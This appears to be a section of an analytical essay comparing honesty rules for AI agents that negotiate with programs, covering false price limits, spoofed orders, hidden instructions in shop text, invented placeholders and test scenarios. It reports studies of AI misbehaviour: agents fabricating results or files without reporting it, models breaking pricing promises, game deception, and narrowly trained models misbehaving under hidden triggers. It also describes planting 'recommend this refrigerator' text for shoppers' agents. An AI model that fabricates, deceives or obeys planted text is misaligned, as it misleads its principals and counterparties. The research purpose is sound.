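| | Human-reader rule | Principal rule | Shared-channel rule | No-lies rule | Bluffing rule |
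|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Allowed unless a person reads it | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the marketplace |
| False order | Allowed unless a person reads it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if an order implies a wish to trade | Depends on the exchange |
| Hidden text | Allowed until an agent repeats it to a shopper | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
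| Placeholder | Allowed until a person reads it | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Test | Allowed | Allowed if the shopkeeper's developer agrees | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on accepted testing practice |

The no-lies rule forbids the false price limit but still lets the agent bargain. The agent can offer $700, refuse to say how high it would go, and walk away from a higher price. The shared-channel rule allows the lie because only one seller receives it. This seems like a defect, since a shopping service with a million users could tell the same private lie a million times a day.

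The human-reader rule gives an odd result for the false order. Whether the order is acceptable depends on whether a person is watching the order book, even though the market maker loses the same amount either way.

Most of the rules easily handle the hidden line about noise. But if the line instead says "recommend this refrigerator", it asserts nothing, so the no-lies rule allows it. A developer that adopts that rule therefore needs a separate ban on planting instructions for other people's agents. The ban shouldn't cover all text written for software, because shops have good reasons to publish prices and stock codes in a form that programs can read. A sensible test is whether the shop would be willing to show a customer the same words.

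A rule that only forbids an agent to assert what it believes is false doesn't rule out misleading placeholders. If an agent booking movers doesn't know how many flights of stairs there are and enters 0 on the company's form, it hasn't broken the rule, because it doesn't believe that 0 is false. But the company may send two movers to a job that needs four. A better rule would forbid an agent to assert anything it doesn't believe. If the form's instructions said to enter 99 for "unknown", the agent could do so without misleading anyone, because the company has decided what 99 means.

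The no-lies rule is hardest to defend for the test. Developers need to know what a system does in an emergency, and they can't bankrupt real suppliers to find out. The tester could avoid lying by asking the shopkeeper to imagine a bankruptcy, but a system may behave differently when it knows that the emergency is imaginary. Anthropic's constitution says that the company cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against the need for artificial scenarios. If tests are exempt from the rule, a developer that often invents emergencies will find it hard to convince its system of a real one. It could reduce this problem by keeping some kinds of message, such as promises about the system's own future, out of its tests.

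### An early standard for sincere programs

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models. They expected programs from different companies to trade and share information, and wanted a common language for them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a specification of message types for such a language, including "request", "refuse" and "inform" (FIPA, 2002). It defines each type partly by what the sender must believe.

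Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if *i* believes φ and doesn't already think that *j* has a view about whether φ is true. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ. In symbols:

Condition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Bifⱼφ means that *j* either believes φ or believes ¬φ, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is uncertain which is true but thinks one more likely.

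The first part of the condition, Bᵢφ, requires sincerity. It also rules out the placeholder, because an agent that knows nothing about the stairs doesn't believe there are 0 flights. Such an agent can send a "refuse" message instead. A program that receives an "inform" message may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the program to believe φ too. Whether the program does believe φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

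FIPA left two problems open. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example when protecting confidential information, and it excluded such cases from the standard. In an annex, it acknowledged that it had not worked out how to show that a given program complies.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticised this approach in 1998, when the standard was still a draft. He argued that nobody outside a program can determine what it believes. Most programs keep no list of beliefs that an inspector could read, and two programs with identical lists may act differently because the rest of their code differs. If the designer decides which part of a program counts as its beliefs, the program complies whenever the designer says it does.

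He also objected that the condition blocks harmless messages. Suppose two agents have settled on a price of $5, and one writes "Okay, so the price is $5" to close the deal. The condition forbids this message because the sender already believes that the other agent knows the price.

Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead of private beliefs. In his marketplace example, a seller must answer requests for a price, quote the same price to different buyers within a set period, and honour a quote if the buyer accepts it in time. A buyer who agrees to a price must have the money. Anyone with the messages and payment records can check these commitments without seeing either side's code.

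An exchange could deal with false orders in the same way, by requiring every order to stay open for at least one second. Coscia's programs would have broken that rule tens of thousands of times, and nobody would have had to prove what he intended. But the rule would also hurt honest market makers, who need to cancel quickly when news makes their prices wrong. A spoofer could also get around it by waiting a second before canceling.

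Commitments work less well for facts about the world, because a seller can honour every quote and still lie about the noise. Commitments also need enforcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises when they benefit from doing so, as the models in the vending simulation broke their pricing agreements. A marketplace could require a deposit that an agent's principal loses if the agent breaks a commitment.

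### Falsehoods that an agent should have recognised

Another way to avoid the problem of beliefs is to judge statements by whether they are true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish the two standards like this:

Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S.

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

No system can be right about everything, so "Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An assessor considers what information the system had and how well current AI understands the subject, but not why the system made the statement. The proposal mainly concerns what AI systems tell people, though according to a footnote, similarly high standards would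 probably be beneficial between AI systems too.

The false price limit is easy to judge under this standard. The agent's instructions gave a limit of $800, so an assessor who has them can see that the agent should have known $700 was false. The placeholder also fails, because the agent gave an exact number without any information to base it on. Evans and colleagues would almost always let a system stay silent, and they would be more lenient toward one that said how unsure it was.

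Evans and colleagues also point out that a rule about honesty alone can reward ignorance. Suppose a manufacturer gives its sales agent a brochure that describes a refrigerator as quiet, but withholds the noise tests. The agent then believes what it tells buyers, so it is honest. Evans and colleagues would hold the manufacturer responsible because it gave its own system misleading information. If a buyer's agent repeated the claim after finding it in a source it had good reason to trust, they would not consider that negligent.

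The main worry about their proposal is who decides what is true. They fear that political interests could take control of the institutions that judge AI systems' statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. This worry seems less serious for commerce between agents, where most disputes would concern prices, stock and measurements. A bigger limitation is that the standard covers only statements. It doesn't clearly apply to a false order, and it lets a seller's agent mislead by choosing which true things to mention.

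Evans and colleagues suggest that a listener can deal with selective truths by asking further questions, such as whether an independent auditor would say the speaker had been misleading. A human buyer would soon tire of asking this, but an agent could ask it in every negotiation. A seller's agent that follows the standard would have to answer truthfully or decline, and the buyer's agent could treat a refusal as a warning. The question helps little if the seller's agent is willing to lie in its answer.

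### Signed claims

Payment protocols offer a way to make some lies useless instead of forbidding them. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It has since passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on logging in without passwords. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase made while the user is away goes roughly like this:

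1. The user approves a set of conditions on a trusted screen, which produces a signed record of them called an open mandate. The conditions might be a refrigerator of a certain size and a budget of $800.
2. The agent finds a refrigerator, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the item and its price.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that particular checkout. A digital fingerprint ties the two together, so nobody can change the item or price unnoticed.
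4. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which either side can produce in a dispute.

Ordinary code must do this checking because the protocol treats any AI agent as a potential attacker. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as records of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

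The protocol also lets an agent keep its price limit secret during a negotiation, so it has one less excuse to lie about the limit. The agent may reveal only the conditions the other side needs to check, and the budget goes to the payment companies after the merchant has set the price. The exception is a merchant that processes its own payments, which might learn the budget and remember it for the next negotiation.

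A signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A merchant could sign a checkout that describes a noisy refrigerator as quiet. The signature would still help the buyer, because the merchant couldn't later deny making the claim. AP2 leaves negotiation to other protocols, so an agent can still invent a rival's quote before anyone signs.

A marketplace could extend the idea to those quotes. If an agent says that another store charges $650, the seller's program could ask for that store's signed offer and ignore the claim without it. Opus 5.5's story about $1.00 sodas would then have achieved nothing. An agent could still mislead the seller with a genuine offer for a damaged item or a cheaper model, so the offer would have to state the exact model and its condition. Sellers could also use the signed offers being passed around to check that their rivals are keeping to a price-fixing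 agreement.

### Intentions, effects and later readers

Rules about the sender's beliefs are hard to verify, even for language models, which can answer questions about what they believe. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief fairly well, but they needed several responses about each case, which nobody collects during an ordinary sale. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that automated lie detectors fail when models play roles and can pick up patterns unrelated to lying. In practice, anyone who enforces the no-lies rule will probably check what information the agent had, which brings the rule close to the standard in *Truthful AI*.

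The principal rule and the shared-channel rule depend on whether a message misleads, so the sender has to predict how the receiver will react. In the earlier example of the large bids, a false bid cost the trading program money before its owner retrained it and hardly affected it afterwards. The sender couldn't have told from outside whether the program had been retrained. A replay test can show later whether a message misled the receiver, but an agent needs to know before it sends the message. Evans and colleagues similarly rejected a standard based on damage because tracing the effects of each statement would be very expensive.

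Each exchange or marketplace could publish what its messages imply, as the Chicago exchange did for orders. Judges could instead ask how a typical program would react, as they ask about a reasonable investor in securities cases, but this would be less practical because a three-cent pricing rule and a language model have so little in common that no program is typical.

The human-reader rule avoids both difficulties if the sender knows that no person will ever read the message, but the sender can seldom be certain of this. Suppose an agent sends 50 false messages to programs in a day, and each has an independent 2% chance of reaching a person who acts on it. The chance that at least one reaches such a person is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The rule also gives the sender a reason to avoid finding out who reads its messages.

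Placeholders are especially likely to cause this sort of mistake, because an invented number looks like a real one once it is in a database. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models as agents that ran into obstacles. The agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricated files, without reporting it. Changing their instructions to discourage this helped only to a limited extent. Teaching agents that it's fine to give software invented values would probably make this worse.

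### The case for permitting bluffs

In the card game Bluff, players put cards face down and announce what they are, often falsely. An AI system that strictly followed the no-lies rule couldn't play, and its opponents would gain nothing from its honesty. Supporters of the bluffing rule say some markets are like this. If everybody in a market exaggerates, nobody believes the exaggerations, and an agent that has to tell the truth puts its user at a disadvantage.

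If everyone treats a stated price limit as an opening offer, stating one hardly asserts anything, and the no-lies rule may already allow it. The claim that nobody believes the exaggerations therefore gives little reason to choose one rule over the other. The two rules differ only where a setting permits false statements that the other side still partly believes.

The argument about disadvantage is better. Suppose a marketplace asks both agents for their limits and sets the price halfway between them. The buyer would pay up to $800 for the refrigerator, and the seller would accept $650.

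| Buyer's agent states | Seller's agent states | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $800 (true) | $650 (true) | $725 |
| $700 | $650 (true) | $675 |
| $800 (true) | $750 | $775 |
| $700 | $750 | No sale |

Each agent can gain $50 by lying to an honest opponent. If both lie, they lose a sale worth $150 to their two principals combined. An honest buyer's agent that faces a lying seller's agent still buys the refrigerator for $25 less than its limit, but if it lied too, it would lose the refrigerator. Smaller lies could still leave room for a sale, so honesty isn't always the better strategy in this marketplace. But a marketplace can remove most of the disadvantage of honesty by letting agents make offers instead of asking them for their limits.

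Permission to lie can also make true statements less useful. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent has private information that it can reveal or deny having. Without being told to deceive, the models did so in an average of 73% of cases, with rates ranging from 6% to 100% across models. When an informed agent was honest, the other players' scepticism limited the effect of its honesty.

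### Whether lying to machines could spread

A model that learns to bluff programs might also start lying to people. Nobody seems to have trained a model to lie only to machines and then checked what it tells people. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave in one narrow setting.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that narrow training on bad examples made models more dishonest under pressure, even when only 1% of the training examples were bad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that a model could also become less honest by learning from conversations that biased users had rewarded. An agent that learns from its own sales could become less honest in a similar way if the seller's programs rewarded it whenever it lied.

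Training can also leave a model that misbehaves only in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish, then asked it questions unrelated to recipes. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions they report. But when they changed one question from being bored on a road trip to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. If an exception for machines worked like this, a model might seem honest with people in ordinary tests but misbehave with a person who happened to write like a program.

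Another of their experiments was closer to a bluffing exception. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so and to answer everything else truthfully. Under the same instruction, the model then gave harmful answers to 11.6% of questions that weren't trivia if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and to 21.6% if the wrong answers came from a different model. The model trained on its own answers gave no harmful answers when the researchers replaced the instruction with a harmless one or with one asking for right answers. The exception therefore didn't carry over to the other instructions, but under the original one the model did worse things than it had been allowed to do.

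A model may still act on an exception after being told that it doesn't apply. Dubiński and colleagues trained another set of models to answer as Hitler when instructed to adopt an unexpected character. Some later claimed to be Hitler even when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character. By analogy, the instruction "a person is reading this, so don't bluff" might lead a model to bluff.

The researchers say these experiments are small and artificial, and poisoned recipes are much worse than exaggerated price limits. A developer that permitted mild bluffing and explained why might see no such effect. There is also some evidence that honesty can carry over from one kind of task to another. *Four Bridges* tested two of other researchers' methods for making models report honestly on themselves, and both also reduced deception in the game. This is a reason to prefer one honesty rule for all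 readers, since a developer could then train the same habit everywhere.

### Tests that could decide between the rules

Researchers could test whether lying to machines makes a model more likely to lie to people by training two groups of copies of the same model. One group would negotiate under the no-lies rule, and the other would be allowed to bluff programs but not people. Both groups would then deal with people in other settings, such as answering customers' questions or reporting on their own work. Some of those people should write in short lists of numbers, as a program would, because ordinary conversations could miss the effect that Dubiński and colleagues found.

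If the first group made false statements in 2% of conversations with people and the second in 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 conversations with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also train many copies in each way, because in the Hitler experiment the same training and test instruction produced some copies that never claimed to be Hitler and others that claimed it 90% of the time. A clear increase in lies to people would be a strong argument against both the bluffing rule and the human-reader rule. If lies to people did not increase, even in conversations that looked like machine traffic, the main remaining objections to those rules would be the harm to principals and the risk that people would later read the messages.

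The researchers also need a reliable way to identify lies. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and get its facts right without being honest, so neither result proves honesty. Lies are easier to identify in situations where the truth is fixed in advance. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five such situations, including the card game Bluff, a car sale, and a job candidate who can claim to have a better offer from another employer. Because the designers specify the whole situation, a program can label each deception without a human judge. Researchers could also use these situations to measure how much worse agents' deals are when they must follow the no-lies rule than when they may bluff.

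A separate test could check whether people can apply the rules consistently. Researchers could ask several groups of lawyers and engineers to apply all five rules to the same 200 logged messages. If the groups agreed on 95% of the messages under the no-lies rule but only 60% under the shared-channel rule, the shared-channel rule would need more precise definitions before anyone could fairly punish an agent's principal for breaking it.

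The most useful evidence for the human-reader rule would come from companies' own records. A company could sample the messages its agents sent to programs and trace how many later reached a person, either directly or as a number in a report. An exception for machine readers might cause few mistakes if only one in 100,000 did, but if one in 20 did, the company's agents would in effect be writing to people every day.
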